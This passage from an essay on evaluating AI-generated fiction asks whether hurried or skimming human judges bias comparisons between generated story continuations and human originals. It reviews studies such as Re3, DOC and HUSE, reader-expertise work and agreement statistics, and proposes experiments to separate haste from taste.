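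Other researchers have avoided the problem. Karpinska and colleagues limited both the human stories and GPT-2's to 150 words. *MAUVE* (2021), which compared machine-written continuations of text from the web, told judges not to worry about abrupt endings. Shorter text does not always have an advantage. In *Agents' Room* (2024), judges preferred stories by professional writers to complete stories that several models had planned and written together. Across all comparisons, excluding ties, they chose the longer story about 51% of the time.

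The GPT-3 result shows that people can rate generated text above human text even when there is no earlier story to forget. So if judges prefer a generated continuation of a long story to the original, that alone is not evidence that they skimmed.

### Tests with recent models

GPT-2 and a small Qwen model often fail to write a plausible next page, so the argument needs tests with better generators. Li and colleagues come closest to such a test. They took the openings of eight suspenseful stories and eight stand-up comedy routines, and collected the human continuation and four generated ones for each. Three people rated each of the 80 continuations on six criteria. Raters earned $35 an hour and spent about six minutes on each text, which was typically no more than a few hundred words long, so they had enough time and pay to read closely.

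None of the differences in their ratings remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. This doesn't mean that the models wrote as well as the people, because with only eight openings of each kind, the study could easily have missed a moderate lead for either side.

The suspense stories also lacked most of what distinguishes one writer's prose from another's. The researchers showed every story, human or generated, as a series of short summaries to keep wording and length from affecting the results, so the comparison was between plots. A summary can preserve a reference back to a major event, but it may well drop a passing mention of a file.

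One of the six criteria, surprise, did require raters to remember earlier parts of the story, which most questions that evaluators ask about stories do not. Raters could give the top score only if the ending surprised them and the story had contained enough clues to predict it, so someone who had forgotten the clues could not apply the standard. Li and colleagues adapted the criterion from the benchmark *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*.

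The researchers considered a full study of which continuations people prefer, but decided against it because judges disagreed so much that reliable estimates would have required a "prohibitively large labeling budget". Instead, they used human ratings to check a model that scores suspense and humour, then used that model to compare the methods. In another part of the study, participants read the human continuation and then picked which of two generated continuations came closer to its level of suspense or humour.

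Many recent evaluations use the original this way, as the standard for judging generated text. In *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025), five literature students scored how closely generated continuations of novels resembled the real ones. In *Pastiche Novel Generation Creating* (2025), two annotators compared generated continuations of the Chinese classic *Dream of the Red Chamber* with the true text and chose the best model. Judges in these two studies had no way to express a preference for generated text over the original. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) used Gurung and Lapata's procedure for judging next chapters and again compared models only with each other.

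*StoryAlign* (2026) trains models to score stories. Some of its test pairs contain a human story and a generated one, and the others contain two generated stories. The human story always counts as the better one in a mixed pair, so the pairs cannot show how often readers would have chosen the generated story.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that general readers preferred generated prose when they judged the writing quality of short excerpts. Readers with formal training in writing preferred the human excerpts when the models had only been prompted, but favoured the generated ones after the models had been trained further on an author's books. Because the excerpts were short, these results don't show what readers prefer when they have a long context to skim.

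### Has anyone shown that skimming is the cause?

No published study seems to have found the predicted preference for generated continuations over originals in a long story. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because no study seems to have let judges choose freely between the author's continuation of a long story and one from a model that writes convincing prose. The originals won nearly every comparison in Gurung and Lapata's first trials, but that is weak evidence of how they would do against a current model.

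No one has isolated the effect of skimming, either. None of the four studies varied how much of the context judges read. Akoury and colleagues removed the context in their STORIUM experiment, but their workers rated only generated entries and did not compare them with originals.

An experiment could separate skimming from the other explanations by showing the same pairs of continuations to two groups of judges, one that reads the whole context and one that reads only the last page. If the skimming explanation is right, the original should win less often in the second group, mostly because of pairs where the original depends on much earlier text. A missing ending or an old-fashioned style would hurt the original in both groups, so neither could easily produce that pattern.

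Such a study need not be very large. If close readers chose the original 70% of the time and skimmers 40%, as in the invented figures from the first section, about 42 judgments in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the true figures were 60% and 50%, the study would need about 390 in each group. These numbers assume independent judgments, so a study in which several people judge the same story would need more.

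Even the larger version is affordable for stories of moderate length. Reading a 5,000-word context and two 500-word continuations takes 23 minutes and costs $5.77 at $15 an hour, so 390 close readings would cost about $2,250. Li and colleagues paid for 147 hours of participants' time at $35 an hour, or roughly $5,200. A whole novel would cost far more, since 100,000 words take more than six hours to read.

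## Is the difference one of haste or of taste?

Judges who had the time and the pay to read everything might still choose the generated continuation. Many people like clear, conventional prose, and some may prefer it to a novelist's prose however closely they read. The argument about skimming depends on p, the share of close readers' choices that go to the original, being above one half. If p is 0.43 because of the judges' tastes, the original loses even when nobody skims. That result would not count as reversed in the sense of the first section.

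### The same excerpts, two kinds of reader

The figure of 0.43 comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, in which trained and untrained readers judged the same texts. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per excerpt to imitate well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. They gave the same instructions to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The instructions consisted of 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the excerpt should contain. The researchers call this in-context prompting.

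The 28 writers and 516 college-educated native English speakers from Prolific then compared human excerpts with generated ones, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own excerpt. In one task, readers chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Three writers and about 20 Prolific readers judged each pair.

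The researchers report odds ratios, which divide the odds that a reader picks the generated excerpt by the odds that a reader picks the human one. With only two options, this is the square of the ordinary odds, or (P / (1 − P))² if readers pick the generated excerpt with probability P. The trained readers' odds ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means that they picked the generated excerpt about 27% of the time, although the researchers describe it as an eightfold preference for human writing. The table converts each odds ratio into a percentage. The last two rows are for models with further training, described below.

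| Readers and models | Style: odds ratio | Style: generated chosen | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: generated chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, prompted models | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Trained readers, fine-tuned models | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

When judging quality, trained readers chose the human excerpt over one from a prompted model 73% of the time, but general readers did so only 43% of the time.

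Agreement within the groups differed just as much. Fleiss' kappa was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality among trained readers, but only 0.10 and 0.08 among general readers. The researchers had expected general readers to disagree because their tastes vary, but careless readers would disagree too. Random clicking can't explain the general readers' preference, however, because it shrinks a lead without reversing it. To reach 57%, general readers must have liked the generated prose or skimmed in a way that favoured it.

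Crowd workers had a reason to skim. Two 450-word excerpts take about three and a half minutes to read at 260 words a minute, but the researchers excluded people for haste only if they spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, so someone could read just the opening of each excerpt and still pass. Participants also had to explain their choices in two or three sentences. The researchers checked for generic or off-topic explanations and excluded anyone who had used a model to write them, so most of the remaining readers had probably looked at the text. The researchers suggest that general readers may have focused more on surface features such as grammar, clarity and flow, which a person can judge from a few lines.

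General readers earned about $15 an hour, while trained readers earned $7.50 for each quality comparison, or half an hour's pay at the general readers' rate. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of training and time spent, and the earlier one between English teachers and crowd workers has the same problem. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, and people from similar writing programmes may share ideas about good prose that other careful readers do not.

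The researchers also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI-written passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. These readers were not paid by the task, so they had no financial reason to rush, though they may still have done so.

Forgetting cannot explain why the general readers leaned towards generated prose, because a standalone 450-word excerpt has no references to much earlier passages for them to miss. In a long story, forgetting could make them lean further that way.

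### Careful readers can prefer generated prose too

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on chosen texts. They made 30 versions, each trained on the complete works of one living author except the passage it would have to imitate. Each version wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for that author.

Trained readers now chose the generated excerpt 58% of the time for quality (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%) and 74% of the time for style. Their agreement about quality rose to 0.67, so they mostly judged the same excerpts to be good or bad. General readers favoured the generated text by a wider margin, but still agreed little about which excerpts were better written (0.12).

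In an example concerning the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, GPT-4o, with prompting alone, wrote that the weeks stretched out "like an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two of them complained about the noodle. When they compared the same human excerpt with the fine-tuned model's attempt, all three preferred the model's, two of them for its stronger narrative voice. Their verdict is hard to attribute to haste, because they were paid amply to read every word and quoted the phrases behind their decisions.

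Fine-tuning also raises a doubt about why trained readers had rejected the earlier, prompted excerpts. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose prompted excerpts with higher Pangram scores, while general readers' choices were much less closely related to the scores. Trained readers may have recognised habits typical of AI writing and marked the text down for them as well as for its quality. Cliché density accounted for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and trained readers' choices.

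The reversal is limited evidence about original continuations, for two reasons. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the fine-tuned excerpts, which would please anyone who judges by surface polish. The human writers were also imitating another author from a summary. Nobody chose between a generated excerpt and the passage Han Kang herself wrote, so the 43% reflects general readers' taste for skilled imitations and might be different for the originals.

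### Poems that "don't make sense"

The debate over whether haste or taste explains readers' preferences has been most explicit about poetry. Porter and Machery (2024) had ChatGPT write poems in the styles of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked some Prolific participants to guess whether a person or a machine had written each poem, and others to rate the poems. Non-expert readers were more likely to think a person had written ChatGPT's poems than the poets' own, and they rated ChatGPT's more favourably.

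Porter and Machery attribute this to taste. They think non-experts like ChatGPT's poems because they express feelings and ideas in direct language. Because these readers expect a machine to write badly, they take their enjoyment as a sign that a person wrote the poem.

The Luddite, a blog critical of AI research, blames haste instead. It argues that Prolific pays by the task, which rewards speed, and that people in a hurry prefer whatever is easy. It says participants skimmed each poem and asked themselves only whether they had understood it. As evidence, it cites their explanations of their guesses, which used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about the human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's.

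Both accounts predict those numbers. Someone who spends twenty seconds on T. S. Eliot may find that he makes no sense, but so may someone who spends ten minutes. The Luddite has no timings and infers the haste from how Prolific pays. Still, the objection points to a kind of haste that timings might not show. A difficult poem usually needs rereading, and a participant can read every word of a short one in under a minute without going back. Someone puzzled by a scene in a story may likewise need to stop and think about what came earlier, even if they have read all of it.

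The blog also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who found that a simple rule about stanzas and rhyme separates the two sets of poems with about 88% accuracy. The rule is better evidence that ChatGPT's poems were conventional in form, which a taste for the conventional would favour, than that the participants weren't paying attention. Davis worked out his rule from poems whose authorship he knew, while participants had no answers to learn from and could have noticed the regular rhymes without knowing that they pointed to ChatGPT. Davis also found that one of the supposed Chaucer imitations was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*.

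Porter and Machery report that participants rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, another influence that has little to do with either haste or taste in prose. If trained readers can recognise a model's style, as the Pangram results hint, hiding the labels may not fully protect a study from this prejudice.

### Do different readers want different things?

Taste might also explain why published studies contradict one another. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalysed five collections of stories and ratings, with a total of 101 readers. More expert readers favoured the generated text far less often. The table shows four of the five collections.

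| Texts | Readers | Generated text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by a small model and by average writers | Business students | 58% |
| Stories by 12 models and by people, all from one prompt | Literature students | 23% |
| Film synopses by GPT-4 and by the novelist Patricio Pron | Critics and other literary experts | 13% |
| Stories by three chatbots and from *The New Yorker* | Professional writers and other literary experts | 2% |

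The researchers measured 17 features of every text, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, spread of topics and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a separate statistical model to predict which of two texts that reader had rated higher, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions. They then grouped readers for whom these contributions were similar, without using information about who was an expert.

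Readers fell into two groups. In the first, which included most lay readers, the best predictors of preference included sentence length and complexity, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. In the second, which included most experts, the range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and how feeling changed through the story mattered more. Literature students were divided between the two. The generated synopses that lay readers tended to prefer scored as easier to read than the human ones on a syllable-based formula, but they also had longer, more elaborate sentences and a richer vocabulary, so lay readers did not simply want short words and short sentences.

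The steep fall in the table exaggerates the effect of expertise, because the texts changed along with the readers. The business students compared a small model's writing with that of ordinary writers, while the experts in the last row compared chatbots' writing with that of *The New Yorker*. The grouping of readers has the same weakness. Readers of the same collection may look alike partly because they read the same texts, since a measurement that hardly varies within a collection cannot help predict anyone's choices there. The comparison of trained and general readers above avoids this problem, and those groups still disagreed, so the difference between readers is more likely to be real.

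The difference could still come from how they read. A reader can see sentence length and vocabulary in the first paragraph, but has to read the whole text to see its range of topics and changes in emotion. A skimmer would therefore rely on much the same features as a careful reader who likes elaborate but readable prose. Reading times could have distinguished the two, but Marco and colleagues did not include any in their statistical models. The lay group also included Mechanical Turk workers from the benchmark *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, and the clearest evidence of rushing comes from Mechanical Turk.

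### Did the fastest judge decide differently?

The slowest of the seven annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* took almost four times as long to read a pair of stories as the fastest. The researchers selected them, all English and psychology undergraduates, from 70 applicants. Each earned $100 for judging 60 pairs, however long it took. A model wrote both stories in every pair, so we can't use the annotators' choices to learn about human originals, but we can check whether faster annotators chose differently from slower ones.

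The stories averaged about 534 words. To finish a pair in 108 seconds, the fastest annotator would have had to read almost 600 words a minute, even without spending any time on the six questions. That is well above Carver's rate for skimming. The researchers kept the answers because the annotator was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. Training may explain some of the speed, but a steady pace does not rule out skimming.

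In 40 of the pairs, annotators chose between a story by GPT-5 and one by GPT-4o. The fastest annotator chose GPT-5's story 31 times, and the other six chose it an average of 23.5 times. Annotators 1, 4 and 7, whom the researchers describe as much slower, chose it 15, 16 and 36 times, so the lowest and highest counts both came from slow readers. These choices don't consistently rise or fall with reading speed, but with only one very fast reader, the study can't show that speed has no effect.

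Under Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5's story was the more surprising one in every pair, so the fastest reader usually picked the less predictable text. If the stories were equally good, typicality bias would favour the more predictable one. But GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average, and annotators as a group tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. A hurried judge may respond to short sentences, which can make a story easy to read even when its text is surprising.

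The remaining 20 pairs compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, whose sentences were almost equally long. The annotators leaned towards V3, the more predictable model, giving it 57% of their votes. Neither this lean nor the one towards GPT-5 was statistically significant.

The figures so far come from the November 2026 version of the study. The September version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* differs in ways that matter here:

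| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in results without the fastest annotator | About 2 to 4 points | 0.2 to 1.9 points |
| GPT-5's share of votes, standard setting | 60.0% (52.6 to 69.5) | 60.0% (43.4 to 77.5) |
| GPT-5's share of votes, more reasoning | 62.9% (55.9 to 72.7) | 62.9% (45.7 to 80.8) |
| Researchers' explanation of the disagreement | Close stories, subjectivity or noise | Genuine differences between readers |

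The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The newer ones are wider and include 50%, so they no longer show a clear preference for GPT-5. The newer version also gives the fastest annotator less influence on the overall results.

The older version's caution about the cause of the disagreement still seems right. Krippendorff's alpha for overall preference was only 0.038. The researchers argue that the annotators weren't answering at random, because for six of the seven, overall preference closely followed their answers on at least one other question, such as empathy or engagement. But someone who forms a quick impression and ticks the same story for several questions would produce the same pattern. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven annotators agreed. Seven people flipping coins would agree on about one pair in 60, so three is weak evidence.

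The annotators' comments are better evidence of a difference in taste. For one pair of stories about a forgotten god, one annotator chose the first for its straightforward account of the stages of life, while another chose the second because it went deeper into the god's character. Both had evidently read enough to give a reason, and it is not clear that more time would have led them to agree.

### How to tell them apart

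An experiment would have to vary reading time and training separately. Lay and trained readers would judge the same long stories for the same hourly pay, and the researchers would randomly assign half of each group to a hurried condition. The assignment should be random because people who choose to read slowly may also have different tastes. The table shows how often each group would choose the original under two simple assumptions. The first row uses the invented figures of 40% for skimmers and 70% for close readers. The second uses the rates at which general and trained readers chose the human excerpts.

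| If the cause is | Lay, hurried | Lay, unhurried | Trained, hurried | Trained, unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste alone | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Taste alone | 43% | 43% | 73% | 73% |

The hurried lay readers, who are much like the judges in most published evaluations, give almost the same result in both rows, so the unhurried lay readers are the informative group. If extra time moves their choices towards the original, haste was at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, they probably prefer the other continuation.

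A simpler check is to remind readers of what they may have missed. In the invented story about the woman at the ticket window, researchers could let readers choose between the scissors and the cheaper train, remind them of the ring in her hem, and let them choose again. Readers who switch had probably forgotten the ring or failed to make the connection. Those who remembered it may still prefer the cheaper train as a matter of taste, because hidden jewellery seems like a tired device. The reminder also hints at which answer the researchers want, so a second group should be reminded of a detail from the same chapter that has no bearing on either continuation. Only switching in the first group beyond the rate in the second would count as evidence of haste.

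## What can an evaluation show if its judges skimmed?

Few published evaluations include such a check, so readers have to decide how far to trust results from judges who may have skimmed. That depends on whether skimming made the judges' choices random or biased them in one direction, and on what the researchers concluded from those choices.

### More judges can make a wrong answer look certain

In the formula from the first section, the original wins (1 − s)p + sq of the comparisons, where s is the share of judgments from skimmers, p is how often close readers choose the original, and q is how often skimmers do. Suppose, with new invented figures, that 70% of judgments come from skimmers, close readers choose the original 80% of the time, and skimmers choose it 35% of the time. The original then wins 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 48.5% of the comparisons, so it narrowly loses even though close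 readers strongly prefer it. If the skimmers had guessed at random, it would have won 59%.

The table shows the chance that the original comes out ahead in studies of different sizes, assuming independent judgments.

| Judgments | Skimmers guess | Skimmers choose the original 35% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 97% | 38% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

With skimmers who lean towards the generated text, the largest study almost always gives the wrong result.

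Judges as a group choose the original less than half the time once the share of skimmers exceeds (p − 0.5) / (p − q), which is two thirds here. If close readers chose the original only 60% of the time, that threshold would fall to 40%. Skimmers are therefore most likely to reverse the result when the two continuations are close in quality, which will happen more often as generators improve.

Condorcet's 1785 result about juries applies here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, he showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out the reverse: if voters are right less than half the time, the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong. A 60–40 vote could come from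 voters who are right 60% of the time or 40% of the time. In a story evaluation, the "right" choice is the one the judges would make after reading closely, and a 60–40 win for the generated text is open to the same two interpretations.

The assumption that judges vote independently is also doubtful. Another work with the same title, *Jury Theorems*, calls it highly problematic even when voters do not communicate. Story judges seldom talk to each other, but they see the same last page, which can mislead them all in the same way.

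Something similar has happened in machine translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd workers and professional translators score the same news translations from 0 to 6. Both groups could scroll through the whole document. One German version was a human translation that linguists had deliberately reworded as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it above all seven machine systems, but the crowd workers ranked it below two of them. In Chinese-to-English translation, the professionals put both human versions first, while the crowd workers put one of them below five machine systems.

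Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate. Some of these rankings could be due to chance, because the crowd's average scores were close together (4.85 to 5.31 for German) and each segment had only one crowd rating. The translation judges also didn't have to remember a story. But a free paraphrase, like a back-reference, can look like a mistake until someone checks it.

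### Why agreement is no defence

Researchers often report agreement among judges as evidence that the judges were careful. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that tight deadlines may inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons" by encouraging superficial judgments.

The invented judges show how this can happen. Suppose the original follows more smoothly from the last few lines in 31% of pairs, and skimmers choose the smoother continuation nine times out of ten. They choose the original about 35% of the time, as before. Two skimmers agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. If researchers shuffle the order on the screen and record which position each judge chose, two judges who guessed would agree half the time, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. The table compares these skimmers with three other groups.

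| Judges | Choose the original | Two judges match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close readers with the same preference on every pair | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| Skimmers who follow the same cue | 35% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Skimmers who lean the same way on every pair | 35% | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| People who guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Choosing the judges with the highest kappa would select skimmers. Low agreement doesn't show that judges read closely either, because the skimmers in the third row barely agree and still put the generated text well ahead. Real close readers would probably agree more than the close readers in the table, since some originals are plainly better than their rivals and others are not.

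Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated a related problem with simulated data in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They created 3,000 examples with known correct labels, added errors like those a human annotator might make, and trained a small neural network on the result. Random errors had little effect on the network, even at low kappas. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and it scored well because the test data contained the same errors. If the true pattern in the data was weak, these shared errors could inflate the network's score even when kappa was above 0.8, the level many researchers in the field treated as a guarantee of quality. They conclude that a single agreement figure cannot show whether errors are random or systematic.

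Hiring experts does not solve this problem. James notes that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share a bias, which could be true of the creative-writing graduates described in the last section.

### What survives of Re3's evaluation

*Re3* is a good test case because it reports the skimming openly. Its system uses GPT-3 to write a plan with a setting, characters and a three-point outline. It then drafts the story in pieces, each time giving the model the plan and what has happened so far. It writes several versions of each piece and keeps the one that fits best. A final stage tries to correct contradictions about the characters. The simpler of two baselines was GPT-3 with a rolling window of at most the last 768 tokens, so the premise presumably dropped out of the window after a page or two.

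Mechanical Turk workers saw a premise and two stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words each, and answered seven questions for $1.50. The instructions told them to skim and estimated that the task would take five minutes. Reading both stories at 260 words a minute takes 15 to 19 minutes. Finishing in five would require 800 to 1,000 words a minute, about twice the rate Carver gave for skimming. Three workers judged each pair, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from −0.05 to 0.20 across five measures and both baselines.

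| Workers' judgment | Rolling window | *Re3* |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the premise | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Coherent overarching plot | 45.7% | 60.0% |
| Interesting | 45.0% | 54.3% |
| Written by a human | 74.0% | 83.3% |
| Contains factual inconsistencies or oddities | 28% | 27% |

The result for relevance is the most reliable. Random errors are very unlikely to produce a lead of 20 points across 100 premises, and a worker can check relevance by reading almost any part of a story. The result also matches the researchers' own reading of the baseline's stories, which they describe as rambling passages that mostly ignore the premise and each other. However, planning may make relevance too easy to spot. In one printed example, the outline's "Sarah learns that she is a millionaire" appears in the story as "Sarah learned that she was a millionaire." A worker looking for the premise will find that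 sentence whether or not the story around it makes sense.

Skimmed judgments can still support a weaker version of the claim about a coherent plot. A skimmer can see that a story ends with the same people and problem it began with, but may not notice whether the events in between lead from the beginning to the end. Another printed story first introduces the heroine's love interest as her best friend's love interest, which a skimmer could easily miss.

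The researchers also cite the 83.3% as strong performance in absolute terms, but it is weak evidence of quality, because workers also thought a human had written 74% of the rambling stories. *Re3*'s own figure ranged from 67.3% to 87.0% over five comparisons with different baselines and workers.

The workers' answers are almost no evidence about long-range consistency. They reported inconsistencies about equally often for the two systems. Removing the stage that corrects contradictions did not significantly change how often they did so, although they called the stories confusing more often without it (28% against 22%). The researchers concluded that this stage contributes little. They are probably right, but their other evidence for this is better. In a separate test on 200 pairs of a story and a set-up, half of them contradictory, the system's contradiction detector scored 0.684, where 0.5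 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also found many uncorrected contradictions when they read the stories themselves. If the stage had worked well, workers reading at that speed might not have noticed. Even Frick and Schüler's readers, who were looking for contradictions in much shorter stories, missed many of them.

*DOC* (2022), which describes a successor with more detailed outlines, tried to reduce the noise. Its stories averaged 3,500 words, but judges compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words that covered the same point in the outline. The researchers also switched from Mechanical Turk to Surge AI. Agreement rose, and the new system beat a version of the old one on relevance to the outline (65.3% to 37.1%) and on plot coherence (67.6% to 45.1%). This is better evidence that detailed planning keeps a passage on topic. But these judges did not compare whole stories, and a passage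 with a coherent plot can still contradict the previous chapter. The researchers report that long-range factual consistency remained a problem in both systems.

### Which conclusions are most at risk?

Claims differ in how much of the story a judge must have read to test them.

| Claim about a generator | What a judge has to know | Risk from skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Its sentences are grammatical and fluent | The passage | Low, mostly noise |
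| Its passages follow from the previous lines | The last page and the passage | Low |
| It keeps to the premise | The premise and samples of the story | Moderate, since repeated keywords can mislead |
| Readers prefer its stories overall | Depends on why they prefer them | Moderate to high |
| Its plot is consistent over many pages | The whole story | High |
| It benefits from a longer memory | The whole story, including small details | Highest |

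In a study of summaries that Gehrmann and colleagues review, Mechanical Turk workers were also better at judging language than content, and their overall scores followed language quality more closely than experts' scores did. Even fluency ratings aren't entirely reliable, since the STORIUM workers agreed on fluency far more when the context was removed.

Skimming affects claims about longer memory most, because skimmers miss the parts of the text where the improvement appears. Suppose close readers prefer the version with more memory 60% of the time, and 70% of judges skim and guess. That version then wins only 53% of comparisons. A study needs about 200 judgments for the usual 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference, but about 2,200 for the same chance of detecting a 53% preference. With 300 judgments, as in *Re3*'s main comparisons, it would detect the 53% preference less than one time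 in five. A null result from skimmers is therefore weak evidence that longer memory does not help. A positive result is more informative, unless the extra memory also makes the story repeat names and phrases that a skimmer would notice.

Comparisons between two similar generators are probably safer than comparisons with an original, because a preference for predictable text may affect both systems about equally. The German results in the translation study offer some support. Crowd workers misplaced the paraphrase, but they ranked the seven machine systems in the same order as the professionals did, except for swapping two neighbouring systems. But for Chinese, the two groups agreed only on which two machine systems were worst.

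### What even close readers cannot see

Even a judge who read every word would miss some faults. A generator that gave every story the same well-written ending could get excellent ratings, because each judge would see that ending only once or twice. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) proposed a score called HUSE that combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities to detect this lack of variety.

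HUSE measures how well an ideal detective could tell generated sentences from human ones. Given equal numbers of each, the probability that a person wrote sentence y in context x is

p_human(y | x) / (p_human(y | x) + p_model(y | x))

The detective therefore needs to know only how likely a person is to write the sentence and how likely the model is to write it. The model supplies the second. To estimate the first, the researchers asked 20 Mechanical Turk workers how typical each sentence was and averaged their answers. On sentences from Reddit, these averages correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of each sentence's frequency.

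They plotted 100 human and 100 generated sentences by these two measures, using average log-probability per word as the model's measure. They then guessed the source of each sentence from its 16 nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice the error rate of these guesses, so a score of 1 means they are no better than chance and 0 means they are all correct. They also calculated the score from the human ratings alone.

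| Generated text | Ratings alone | Ratings and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines, ordinary sampling | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| News headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Story endings, ordinary sampling | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Story endings, retrieved from other stories | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature made the model's headlines almost indistinguishable from human ones when judged by ratings alone, but it halved the combined score because the model became very unlikely to write many of the headlines that people wrote. One of these was "NFL's Bills shake up front office", which workers rated exactly as typical as the model's plainer version, so the problem could not show in the ratings. When the task was to write the last sentence of a very short story, reusing an existing ending raised the score from ratings but reduced the combined score to zero.

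HUSE scores a generator on whether its text can be told apart from the originals, not on which text people prefer. If skimmers consistently found the originals less typical than the generated continuations, the classifier could use that difference to tell them apart, and the generator's score would fall. Random ratings would hide differences and raise the score. But HUSE has been tested on single sentences, and it needs the model's probabilities, which companies do not always disclose. It would also be expensive for long stories. Having 20 people read each of 200 continuations of 500 words, with a 5,000-word context each time, would cost about $21,000 at $15 an hour.

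### Does a choice always express a preference?

Surveys have a longer history with the same problem. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when people rate chatbot answers for training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They distinguish four kinds of response:

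- a non-attitude, when the person has no real preference
- a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out
- a measurement artifact, when the person misreads the task, for example
- a genuine preference, which tends to stay the same over time and across wordings, and to predict what the person does

One person in their data rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical material scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, these figures do not show how common genuine preferences are among all ratings.

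In their second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and excluding very inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The inconsistent ratings therefore did not simply average out. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

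Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inattention explains their results, but reply that the inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. In story evaluation, many skimmers' choices seem best described as constructed preferences. A skimmer who prefers the cheaper train to the scissors may sincerely like it better, but that preference depends on having forgotten the ring.

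Asking the same question twice might not expose this, because someone who skimmed the story both times would probably choose the train both times. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that consistency checks cannot detect people who consistently interpret a question differently from the researchers. For example, a worker who always takes "coherent" to mean "follows from the last paragraph" would pass these checks.

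### What ordinary readers like

One could object that this standard is too high. Many people skim for pleasure, and a company that publishes serial fiction for phones may care more about what those readers enjoy than about what a careful reader would notice. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that it is more valuable to ask how well generated text serves its purpose, including whether it satisfies real users. They also warn against treating every disagreement as an error, because people value different things in a text. On this view, an evaluation by judges who skimmed may be a good measure of first impressions.

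That is a reasonable defence of a claim about popularity, but not of a claim about consistency. If a character dies in chapter two and is alive in chapter nine without explanation, the story contradicts itself however many people enjoy it. Researchers can report which story hurried workers like better as a preference, but they need judges who know the plot to find out which story is more coherent.

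Paid workers may also be poor stand-ins for people who skim by choice. Someone reading a serial has usually followed the earlier chapters over days or weeks and wants to know what happens next. A worker is given all the context at once and earns more per hour by finishing sooner. A reader who skims chapter twenty of a long novel may still remember a convict from chapter one, while a worker may never have read about him. Workers and voluntary skimmers are most alike when the text is short and needs no background, as with a joke or a one-page story.

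Researchers could test whether workers' choices reflect ordinary readers' tastes. If so, the continuation that workers prefer should also get more readers to go on to the next chapter. Neither *Re3*'s evaluation nor *DOC*'s measured this. Choices made after skimming can also affect later readers who never skim, because developers may use those choices to train the next model.

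## How can an evaluation secure close reading?

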